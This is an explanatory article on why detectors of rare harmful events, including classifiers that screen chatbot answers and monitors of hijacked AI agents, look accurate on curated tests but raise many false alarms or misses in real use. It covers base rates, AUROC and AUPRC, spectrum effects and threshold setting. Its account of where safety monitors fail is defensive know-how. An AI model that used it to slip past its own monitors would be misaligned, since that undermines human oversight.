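# Detectors of rare harmful events: how unrepresentative training data and curated tests hide their errors

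## Detectors, rare events and curated test data

A detector is a classifier that gives each item a score and flags the item if the score reaches a threshold. Examples include spam filters, cancer screening tests, network intrusion alarms and the classifiers that AI companies run on chatbot conversations to find dangerous answers. Developers usually test a detector on a curated set, which is data that researchers chose, wrote or filtered rather than sampled at random from real use. If the harmful event is rare in real use, an accuracy figure that is correct for the curated set can be badly wrong for real use. Most of the detector's alarms may be false, or it may miss most of the harmful cases.

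### One detector, from written examples to a million conversations

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to detect harmful answers from its chatbot. Staff write 1,000 example answers, half harmful and half harmless. They train the detector on 600 of these and test it on the other 400, keeping the same even split in both sets. The detector gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the company sets the threshold at 0.5.

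A harmful answer is a "positive" and a harmless one a "negative", so a positive is bad, as in medical testing. Each of the detector's decisions has one of four outcomes. A harmful answer that the detector flags is a true positive, and a harmless answer it flags is a false positive, or false alarm. A harmful answer that scores below the threshold is a false negative, or miss, and a harmless answer that scores below it is a true negative.

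In the test, the detector flags 190 of the 200 harmful answers, so its true-positive rate, the share of positives that it flags, is 95%. Machine-learning papers also call this recall, and medical papers call it sensitivity. The detector flags 4 of the 200 harmless answers, so its false-positive rate, the share of negatives that it flags, is 2%. Medical papers report the complement, specificity, which is 98% here. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which is 190 of 194, or 98%.

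Staff also compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose this detector gets 0.99.

The company then runs the detector on one answer from each of a million ordinary conversations. Suppose 100 of those answers are harmful. The prevalence, or base rate (the share of all items that are positives), has dropped from 50% to 0.01%. Even if both error rates stay the same, the detector wrongly flags 2% of the 999,900 harmless answers, which is almost 20,000 false alarms compared with 95 correct flags. The results get worse if the live answers are also harder to judge than the written ones, as in the last column of the table.

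| | Curated test | Live traffic, same error rates | Live traffic, harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 190 | 95 | 60 |
| Harmful, missed | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Harmless, flagged | 4 | 19,998 | 49,995 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 196 | 979,902 | 949,905 |
| Prevalence | 50% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| True-positive rate | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Precision | 98% | 0.47% | 0.12% |
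| Flag rate (share of all items flagged) | 48.5% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

In the middle column, a reviewer opens about 211 flagged conversations for each harmful one. The AUROC would still be 0.99, because it compares one positive with one negative, regardless of how many of each there are. In the last column, the AUROC would probably fall too, but the company can't measure this because it has no labels on live conversations.

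### Why developers curate

The company had decent reasons for writing its examples. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, collecting 500 harmful answers from random traffic means reading about five million conversations. At one minute each, that would take one person about 83,000 hours, or forty years of work. Harmful chemistry or medicine would need expert labels, which cost more. The conversations are also private. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a company may have promised not to read them. A new product has no traffic to read yet.

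Medical researchers face the same shortage and often solve it with a case–control design, in which they recruit people known to have the disease from one place and people known not to have it from another. A set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless answers is effectively a case–control sample. The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* describes two problems with this design. Because the groups are sampled separately, the data can't show how common the disease is. The sample also tends to include more clear-cut cases than clinicians see in practice, since researchers had to know each person's status before recruiting them. Similarly, someone writing a harmful example starts with the label, and the example is usually plainly harmful.

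### Four ways in which curated data can differ from use

Representative data have the same mix of items, conditions and labels as the setting where the detector will operate. Any difference from that mix is a distribution shift. The term covers several distinct problems, and a fix for one may not help with another.

**Prevalence.** Half of the written answers are harmful, compared with one in ten thousand live answers. If nothing else differs, the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the AUROC stay the same, but precision falls sharply. This is the easiest difference to correct for, because anyone who knows the true prevalence can calculate the new precision with a short formula.

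**The mix of cases within each class.** The harmless examples in the curated set might be recipes and holiday plans, while live traffic includes a nurse asking which dose of a painkiller is fatal and a novelist planning a poisoning. These are hard negatives, harmless items that closely resemble harmful ones. If the test set contains none, the test doesn't measure the detector's false-positive rate on them. The negative mix is the proportion of easy and hard items among the harmless ones. Positives also vary in difficulty. Blatant bomb instructions are easier to flag than a polite answer with one dangerous paragraph.

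**Recording or input conditions.** The same harmful answer may appear in Portuguese, in the middle of forty pages of pasted text, or full of speech-recognition errors. The detector then has to score a different input, even though the answer would let someone do the same things. Tests made up of short, tidy English examples written by staff don't cover these cases.

The people who wrote the test examples may have defined "harmful" as "helps with a crime", while the reviewers of live flags apply a company policy that also forbids insults. The test would then label an insulting but lawful answer harmless even though the reviewers would count it as harmful, and adding more data with the old labels won't fix the mismatch.

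A detector's error rates depend on the mix of cases it is tested on, although people easily mistake them for fixed properties of the detector. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with a medical simulation, based on the observation that most diseases lie on a continuum. For example, a person has diabetes if their blood glucose is above some cut-off, and the test measures glucose with a little error. That error seldom matters for someone far from the cut-off, but it can easily put someone near it on the wrong side. The test's error rates therefore depend on how many people are near the cut-off. In one simulated population, with 20% of people ill and many of them close to the cut-off, the test had a true-positive rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%. In another, also with 20% ill but with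 the sick and the healthy further apart, the rates were 98% and 1%.

Harmfulness in chatbot answers is surely a continuum as well, and written examples tend to sit at its two ends.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also show how this can mislead someone who relies on a published figure. A hypothetical family doctor wants a test for bacterial infection and expects 10% of patients with coughs and colds to be infected. One report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a true-positive rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. At those rates, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected. A second report tested the general population and found rates of 72% and 8%, which lower the chance to 50%. A doctor who used the first report would overestimate the chance of infection, even with the correct prevalence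 of 10%, because the orthopaedic patients were too easy to tell apart from the infected ones.

### How medicine and computer security found the problem

Yerushalmy introduced the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" in 1947 as measures of a diagnostic test, according to Feinstein's *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*. Early theorists treated both as constants. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* reports that Ledley and Lusted thought they depended on the biology of the disease and not on the population being tested. If that were so, a developer could measure them once, in any population, and use the same numbers in every clinic.

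In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that this fails when a study includes too narrow a range of sick or healthy people. The standard example is a blood test for bowel cancer. *How to Use an Article About a Diagnostic Test*, by Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, recounts that researchers measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein in the blood, in 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum and found raised levels in 35. Levels were much lower in healthy people and in people with a variety of other conditions, so the test looked promising for diagnosis and perhaps for screening. But Jaeschke and colleagues note that almost any test can separate the healthy from the severely ill. Later studies tried this one on people with earlier, milder bowel cancers, and on people with other cancers or gut disorders, who were harder to tell apart from bowel cancer patients. The test's accuracy plummeted,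 and doctors stopped using it for both diagnosis and screening.

In computer security, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) and its longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), examine the habit of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagines a small computer site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion there would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The site's figures are assumptions, as Axelsson says, but the conclusion holds even if they are changed considerably. Axelsson also cites studies of power stations and factories which suggest that operators stop believing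 an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

The 1999 version contains a second criticism, which also still applies. A 1998 evaluation of intrusion detectors seemed to show that low false-positive rates were achievable. Axelsson objected that the developers had received training data very similar to the data in the final evaluation, so nobody had properly tested how well the systems avoided raising alarms on harmless activity.

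In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson took this further in *Outside the Closed World*, asking why intrusion detectors built with machine learning did well in research papers but were rarely used on working networks. Part of their answer was the closed-world assumption, in which the developer collects examples of one class and treats everything else as belonging to the other. A detector trained on normal traffic then flags anything unfamiliar. This would work if the training data covered everything harmless, but real networks keep producing odd, harmless traffic that no one thought to collect. For the chatbot company, the nurse's question is this kind of traffic.

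### Is "spectrum bias" a bias?

Medical writers have never agreed on what to call the change in a test's error rates from one group of patients to another. The older name is "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because performance really does vary between groups, and observing that variation is not a mistake. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports the same argument, that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, keeps the older name and takes the view of a doctor treating one patient. Studies tend to report an average over a broad population, and that average may be wrong for the patient's subgroup.

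Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, keep both terms but define them differently. A spectrum effect occurs whenever the true-positive or false-positive rate differs between groups. It becomes a spectrum bias when the likelihood ratio differs too. For a positive result, this ratio is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, and it measures how much the result should raise the odds of disease. If both rates change by the same factor, the ratio stays the same, and a doctor who uses the wrong group's figures still draws the right conclusion from a positive result.

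The data came from 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test and then a more thorough examination. Among women attending routine screening, the smear had a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 6%, giving a likelihood ratio of 12.3. In a clinic for women with earlier abnormal smears, the rates were 93% and 40%, and the ratio was 2.3. About 5% of the screened women had the disease. A doctor who applied the clinic's ratio to them would put the chance of disease after a positive smear at about 12%, while the screening data give about 41%. The doctor would be wrong even though both sets of rates are correct for the groups in which they were measured. Similarly, the chatbot detector's 95% is accurate for written examples and becomes biased only when someone quotes it for live traffic.

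In the smear data, the clinic's false-positive rate was far higher than the screening programme's, so a selected sample can make a test look worse as well as better. A company that fills its curated set with hard negatives may likewise overestimate its false alarms in ordinary use. Some of the gap between the clinic and the screening programme arose because the first readers knew which women were under suspicion, not because the women themselves differed. When pathologists reread the slides without knowing the context, the clinic's false-positive rate fell from 40% to 23%, and the setting no longer had an independent effect on the likelihood ratios in Elie and Coste's model.

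In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) pooled 6,909 studies of medical tests, leaving out case–control designs. Within each group of comparable studies, they compared the quarter with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. The odds of catching a true case were 1.47 times as high in the high-prevalence studies, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. Prevalence probably stands in for severity here, though Murad, Lin and colleagues allow that imperfect reference diagnoses may explain part of the pattern. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied the studies discussed the issue explicitly. Prevalence and the mix of cases are defined separately, but they moved together in these studies, so correcting a test result for prevalence alone is probably not enough.

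## What the arithmetic of rare events shows

### Precision from three numbers

Precision depends on the prevalence *p*, the true-positive rate *t* and the false-positive rate *f*. Among *N* items there are *pN* positives, and the detector flags a share *t* of them, so it raises *ptN* true alarms. The other (1 − *p*)*N* items are negatives, and it flags a share *f* of those, which makes (1 − *p*)*fN* false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels *N*:

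precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose again that 100 of a million conversations are harmful and the detector catches 95 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, half the rate in the earlier example, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Its precision is 95 out of 10,094, or 0.9%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05% reduces the false alarms to about 500 and raises precision to 16%.

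On a balanced test set, the same two detectors have precisions of 99.0% and 99.95%. The gap is less than one percentage point, although the first detector raises twenty times as many false alarms as the second.

| Prevalence | Precision at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.05% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 99.95% |
| 1% | 49% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 66% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 16% |

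The ratio of true to false alarms is *p*/(1 − *p*) multiplied by *t*/*f*, the likelihood ratio from the cervical smear example. There are 9,999 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so true alarms outnumber false ones only if the likelihood ratio is above 9,999. At a true-positive rate of 95%, that requires a false-positive rate below about 0.0095%. Catching more of the harmful conversations barely raises precision. If the detector with the 1% false-positive rate caught all 100, its precision would rise from 0.94% to 0.99%.

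A detector's precision depends partly on how common the harmful event is in the group it runs on. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a blood test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test never misses a case and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Someone picked at random who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. But doctors usually test people with symptoms, among whom the disease is much more common. Similarly, a company could run its detector only on conversations about chemistry, where harmful answers are probably more common. The detector's precision might rise, but it would miss every harmful answer on other topics.

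### AUROC and the precision–recall curve

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at each threshold. Each rate uses items from only one class, so adding more harmless conversations of the same kind doesn't change the curve. AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against the true-positive rate, also called recall. Adding harmless conversations produces more false alarms at each threshold, so precision falls and this curve drops.

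Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers of different quality. They tested each on data sets of 10,000 items, with one, nine or 99 negatives per positive, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same across the three ratios, while its AUPRC changed drastically. In one comparison, the same point on the ROC curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Both figures follow from the precision formula if the true-positive rate at that point is roughly sixty times the false-positive rate.

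A detector that guesses at random gets an AUROC of 0.5 on any data set, but its AUPRC is about equal to the prevalence. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) point to a common image test that treats one of ten categories as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Since 90% of the items are positives, random guessing gets an AUPRC of about 0.90. Hermary and colleagues also compared a data set split 50:50 with one that had 5% positives. AUROC was the same on both, but AUPRC was at least 0.2 lower on the second for most combinations of error rates.

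An AUPRC from a balanced test set therefore doesn't show what the AUPRC will be in use. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the random baseline, dividing by it, and rescaling, but none of these removed the effect of prevalence, because that effect depends on the shape of the classifier's curve. A developer who has the individual scores can better estimate the AUPRC in use by computing the two error rates at every threshold, putting them into the precision formula with the expected prevalence, and averaging the resulting precisions, each weighted by the rise in the true-positive rate at that threshold.

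Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) used this prevalence-weighted AUPRC in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Their detectors check records of an AI agent's tool use, such as email or web browsing, for signs that an attacker has taken control of the agent. One simple detector had an AUROC of 0.879. Its weighted AUPRC was 0.523 when attacks made up 10% of sessions, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. At its chosen threshold and a 2% attack rate, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. In an earlier version of the study, Abbasi and colleagues had instead discarded attack sessions until the test set had the target prevalence. Because that method used fewer of the collected attacks, it made the uncertainty interval for this detector at 2% 2.46 times as wide.

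### Should AUPRC replace AUROC when positives are rare?

Many writers on machine learning think AUROC can mislead when events are rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that it "can be deceptive" when classes are severely imbalanced, because a low false-positive rate may still mean many false positives. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for the same reason.

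McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that imbalance is the wrong reason for choosing between them. They rewrite both areas as averages over the positives. For a positive with score *s*, let *f*(*s*) be the false-positive rate and *q*(*s*) the flag rate if the threshold were at *s*. Then:

AUROC = 1 − average of *f*(*s*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of *f*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)

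Apart from the fixed factor for prevalence, the only difference is the division by the flag rate. Few items score above a very high threshold, so the flag rate there is small, and dividing by it gives more weight to the false positives at the top of the ranking.

Suppose a detector ranks ten items and places the only two harmful ones second and ninth. Its AUROC is 0.5 and its average precision, a standard estimate of AUPRC, is 0.36. Moving the higher harmful item from second to first raises AUROC to 0.5625, and so does moving the lower one from ninth to eighth. But the first change raises average precision to 0.61, while the second raises it only to 0.375. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting a wrongly ordered pair of neighbours adds the same amount to AUROC wherever the pair is, but adds more to AUPRC near the top.

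They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUROC for comparing models when their eventual use is unknown, and for uses such as early cancer screening, where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and people examine only the top-ranked cases, as when chemists pick a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

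They also argue that choosing models by AUPRC is unfair when positives are much rarer in one group of people than in another, because it favours improvements in the group where positives are common. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, optimising AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group, and under the more realistic of two procedures it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Results on four real data sets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences and clearer where prevalences differed more. The proof assumes that scores in the low-prevalence group are perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the items scoring 0.3 are positive. Few detectors would meet that condition.

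McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better under imbalance and found it in 424. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim.

Medical statisticians have reached a similar view. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) agree that AUROC is an incomplete measure of performance, and they say that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. However, they see no grounds for calling it misleading when events are rare.

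The two sides largely agree about the arithmetic. When the events are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, and AUROC doesn't show how many. This doesn't imply that AUROC ranks models wrongly.

McDermott and colleagues' advice on seriously harmful misses is harder to apply to the chatbot company. They favour AUROC for such cases because someone who fears misses will set a low threshold, which makes mistakes far down the ranking important. But a threshold with a 10% false-positive rate would flag about 100,000 harmless conversations in every million. Unless the company can check flagged conversations extremely cheaply, it can only use high thresholds, however much it fears misses, and AUROC gives most of its weight to lower thresholds that the company will never use.

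Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC, the area under the part of the curve with low false-positive rates. In their simulations, it separated two classifiers that the full AUROC could not distinguish and, like the full AUROC, it didn't depend on prevalence. They set the upper limit at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is far too high for the chatbot company. Van Calster and colleagues object to any fixed limit, because the tolerable false-positive rate depends on the prevalence and the true-positive rate. It's simpler to report the two error rates at the intended threshold and the precision they imply at a stated prevalence.

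### The false-positive rate is an average

Even a correctly measured false-positive rate depends on which negatives were in the test. If a share *w*₁ of the negatives are of one type, with false-positive rate *f*₁, a share *w*₂ of another, and so on, the overall rate is a weighted sum:

*f* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Suppose the chatbot detector flags 0.1% of easy harmless conversations, such as recipes and holiday plans, and 10% of hard negatives, such as the nurse's question about fatal doses. If 1% of harmless live conversations are hard, the overall rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%. A curated set can give too low or too high a figure with the same detector:

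| Hard share of the negatives | False-positive rate | False alarms implied per million conversations | Precision implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (easy test set) | 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1% (live traffic) | 0.2% | 1,990 | 4.6% |
| 50% (hard test set) | 5.05% | 50,500 | 0.2% |

The easy test set predicts half the real number of false alarms, and the hard one predicts 25 times too many. A developer relying on the hard set might abandon a usable detector. In live traffic, about half of the false alarms come from the 1% of conversations that are hard. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that security researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true ones. Doing so could reveal this kind of concentration.

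Reporting a separate false-positive rate for each type lets readers apply their own weights. For example, Abbasi and colleagues' simple detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless records and 38.7% of hard negatives. Its overall false-positive rate was 19.2% on a test set where 27% of the negatives were hard. But the weights for live traffic are often guesses. If 5% of the chatbot's harmless conversations were hard instead of 1%, its overall false-positive rate would triple to 0.6%.

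### What a test without false alarms can certify

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the test contains *n* independent negatives, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. For a true rate *f*, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − *f*) raised to the power *n*, and the limit is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *f* is about −*f* when *f* is small, so *nf* is about 3.

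A test with no false alarms on 300 harmless conversations therefore supports a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and supporting a rate of at most 0.01% takes 30,000. The detector that raises 9,999 false alarms in a million conversations would raise none in a test on 300 about one time in twenty. To show that at least half of its alarms would be real, the company would need a test with no false alarms on about 31,600 harmless conversations. If the test produced one false alarm, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and the company would need roughly 50,000 conversations.

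Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users. The service raised no false alarms on English messages in three of six categories (payment fraud, romance scams and gambling harm), each with a little under 120 harmless messages. Using a slightly more cautious interval than 3/*n*, Tuzhykov put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 3.2%. If 1% of messages were harmful, precision could be anywhere from about 20% to 100%. With the same limits at the chatbot company's prevalence of 0.01%, precision could be as low as 0.24%.

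A consultancy commissioned the study, Tuzhykov alone reviewed the labels, and language models wrote all the messages. The harmless messages were deliberately hard to classify, and only 99 of the 1,153 across all languages were everyday messages unrelated to the harms. The service flagged none of those 99, but the sample is so small that the true false-positive rate for everyday messages could still be as high as 3%. Such messages probably make up most of a real platform's traffic, and at that rate a million of them would produce 30,000 false alarms.

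The 3/*n* limit applies only to the population that the negatives came from. A clean test on 30,000 recipe requests sets no limit on the false-positive rate for nurses asking about painkillers. The items must also be independent, and 30,000 paraphrases of 300 questions may carry little more information than the 300 questions. If the company draws 30,000 harmless conversations at random from live traffic and 1% of them are hard, a clean result limits the overall false-positive rate to 0.01%. But the sample includes only about 300 hard negatives, so the limit for those is about 1%.

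The company needs fewer labels than this to test for false alarms on live traffic. Almost every live conversation is harmless, so the company can run the detector on a random sample and read only what it flags. Tuzhykov likewise advises platforms to measure false positives on their own traffic. Misses are harder to measure because they are among the unflagged conversations, which nobody reads. By the same rule, showing that the miss rate is at most 3% takes 100 harmful answers, all of which the detector catches, and a million conversations contain only about that many.

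### Is a detector with mostly false alarms useless?

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) criticises proposals to scan people's devices for illegal material. It predicts that automated scanning would produce so many reports that companies or the police would have to sort them by hand. If they instead raised the threshold for reporting until the volume was manageable without human screening, they would miss most of the serious cases.

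Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, reply that the reporting system already assumes automated detectors make mistakes. They were technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, though they wrote that the paper wasn't government policy. They say that after a detector flags an image, a moderator at the company usually checks it, then an American clearing house for child abuse reports does, and then the national police agency. In 2021 the British agency received 102,842 reports from the clearing house and referred 20,038 to local police forces.

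Those figures don't give the detectors' precision, because the reports had normally passed two checks before reaching Britain, and some were just incomplete. Levy and Robinson also say that companies set up their image-matching tools for very high precision, partly to reduce human review. So their evidence shows that later checks can work when the detector raises few false alarms, but not what would happen at a precision of 1%.

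Some security researchers would rather have analysts sift through more false positives than risk missing an attack. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) takes this approach, even though its models for detecting malicious computer commands raised far more false positives than the developers had expected.

Whether a detector is worth using when most of its alarms are false depends on what happens after an alarm. Scientific American notes that most fire alarms are false, but people tolerate them because the inconvenience is small and a real alarm can save lives. It argues against screening everyone for a rare disease because the medical, financial and psychological harm of false positives outweighs the benefit of finding a few cases.

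Van Calster and colleagues show how to quantify the trade-off between treating cancers and operating unnecessarily. Doctors can use a model called ADNEX to decide whether a woman with an ovarian tumour needs advanced surgery, and a common rule is to operate if the chance of cancer is at least 10%. That rule accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, which implies that the benefit of operating on a cancer is nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. Clinicians from several countries chose thresholds ranging from 5%, which accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, to 40%, which accepts up to 1.5.

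Suppose each check takes the chatbot company's reviewers one minute. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they spend 106 minutes for each harmful conversation they find, or about 168 hours per million conversations. At 0.05%, they spend just over six minutes for each one they find. Nearly two hours is a small effort to find a conversation about making a biological weapon, but an absurd amount of work to find an insult. If the company suspended accounts automatically instead, at a 1% false-positive rate it could punish almost 10,000 innocent users to stop 95 harmful conversations.

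A second check by human reviewers also produces errors. If reviewers correctly recognise 95% of harmful conversations and mistake 1% of harmless ones for harmful, they would pass on 90 harmful and 100 harmless conversations from the 10,094 flagged, raising precision from 0.9% to 47%. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but harmless conversations that a detector wrongly flags may well be harder for people to judge too. Reviewers who see about one real case in every hundred alarms may also stop taking the alarms seriously, as the operators in Axelsson's sources did. Each check also means that someone reads a private conversation, which Levy and Robinson acknowledge when they warn against swamping moderators with innocent content.

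So low precision alone doesn't make a detector useless. A threshold high enough to keep the number of alerts manageable may miss most serious cases, but that depends on how quickly the particular detector's true-positive rate falls as the threshold rises, which has to be measured.

### What the formula cannot supply

Calculating precision requires the prevalence, which is very hard to estimate from the number of alarms. With a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 alarms, and a million that included 100 harmful ones would produce about 10,094. The company could not distinguish these situations by counting alarms, because random variation alone typically changes the count by about 100.

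The formula also can't predict how the true-positive and false-positive rates will change in use. Calculating a new precision from old error rates assumes that the proportion of positives changes but the distribution of scores within each class does not. This assumption tended not to hold for the medical tests that Murad and colleagues pooled.

Abbasi and colleagues found a much larger change when they hid the tool names in their test records to imitate tools that a detector had never seen in training. They kept the same records, labels and threshold. The false-positive rate of their simple detector rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. The rate for a neural network, which had ranked the original records better than the simple detector, rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

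## How thresholds are set and why they stop fitting

The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised far more false alarms without tool names because their thresholds suited only the scores in the training data. Developers choose thresholds using several rules, each of which depends on different things staying the same once the detector is in use.

### The default of 0.5 and the cost of a mistake

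The simplest rule is to flag anything that scores 0.5 or more. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested 12 detectors of AI-written text and measured how often they flagged human writing at common default thresholds. Detectors made by fine-tuning a language model always flagged at least 1% of the human text, and often over 10%. Dugan and colleagues concluded that to use an open-source detector of this type safely, people must first calibrate it on human writing from the domain where they will use it.

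A threshold of 0.5 is right under particular conditions. Let *q* be the probability that an answer is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the answer unflagged has an expected cost of *qM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*A*. Flagging is cheaper if *qM* is larger than (1 − *q*)*A*, which rearranges to:

flag if *q* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, which is also commonly used for deciding whether to operate on ovarian tumours. A chatbot company that considers one miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms should flag any answer with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

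For this rule to work, *q* has to be the probability in live traffic. Suppose the company's scores are calibrated on its balanced data, so that 99% of the test answers scoring 0.99 are harmful. Live answers with the same score are much less likely to be harmful, because harmful answers are so much rarer there. The correction is easiest in odds, which are *q*/(1 − *q*). As with the ratio of true to false alarms, they equal the prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which here compares how often positives and negatives get a particular score. Only the prevalence odds change:

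live odds = test odds × (live prevalence odds / test prevalence odds)

In the balanced data, where half the answers are harmful, a score of 0.99 means the odds that an answer is harmful are 99 to 1. In live traffic, where 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%. A live answer is more likely harmful than harmless only if it scores above 0.9999. A company that leaves its threshold at 0.5 is therefore acting as if one miss were as bad as 9,999 false alarms. That might be reasonable for detecting instructions to make a biological weapon, but few companies would choose it for insults.

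The correction needs very accurate scores. If answers scoring 0.9999 should have scored 0.999, their live probability of harm is 9% instead of 50%, and a test on 400 answers is too small to distinguish the two scores. Like the precision formula, the correction assumes that the scores within each class haven't changed, and extra hard negatives would break that assumption.

### Rules that count alarms or catches

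Developers can choose the threshold from counts instead of probabilities. Suppose the detector's raw scores are normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless answers and 4 for harmful ones.

To get a target false-positive rate, the developer sorts the scores of known harmless items and sets the threshold so that the desired share of them scores above it. For a rate of 1%, the threshold here is 2.33, and the detector catches 95% of harmful answers. Dugan and colleagues used a target of 5% to compare detectors that wrongly flagged the same share of human texts as machine-written. Some detectors can't reach a low target at any threshold. The false-positive rate of ZeroGPT, a commercial service, never fell below 16.9%, presumably because it gave many human texts its highest score.

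A threshold chosen this way depends on the few harmless items with the highest scores. The company has 200 harmless test answers, so a 1% target leaves two of them above the threshold. The true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%, even if the test answers came from live traffic.

A developer can instead set a target for the true-positive rate. Abbasi and colleagues mainly used the threshold that flags 80% of the attacks in the training data. In the bell-curve example, that threshold is 3.16 and gives a false-positive rate of 0.08%. But a worse detector with the same target could flag a large part of all harmless traffic. The known positives are the ones that someone wrote or managed to catch, so they may be easier to detect than the rest. Detectors also usually do better on examples they trained on, so a threshold that flags 80% of those may flag a smaller share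 of new ones.

Alternatively, the company can set the threshold by the number of alerts its reviewers can handle, which requires no labels. If they can read 200 per million conversations, it flags the 200 with the highest scores. In the example, the threshold is then 3.64, and the reviewers see 64 of the 100 harmful answers. If traffic doubles and the company hires nobody, the threshold has to rise to 3.91 and the reviewers see only 54% of the harmful answers, although the detector and the conversations are no worse than before.

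The table applies each rule to the same detector, with 100 harmful answers per million.

| Rule | Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5, calibrated on balanced data | 2.00 | 98% | 2.3% | 22,700 |
| 1% false-positive rate | 2.33 | 95% | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| Least cost, if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms | 2.58 | 92% | 0.50% | 5,000 |
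| 80% true-positive rate | 3.16 | 80% | 0.08% | 790 |
| 200 alerts per million | 3.64 | 64% | 0.014% | 136 |

### When the scores move

Suppose the company chose the threshold of 2.33, and users then start pasting in speech transcripts full of recognition errors. If these errors raise the scores of harmless answers by 1, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 9%, which means about 92,000 false alarms per million conversations. If they instead lower the scores of harmful answers by 1, the true-positive rate falls from 95% to 75%. In both cases, AUROC drops only from 0.998 to 0.983.

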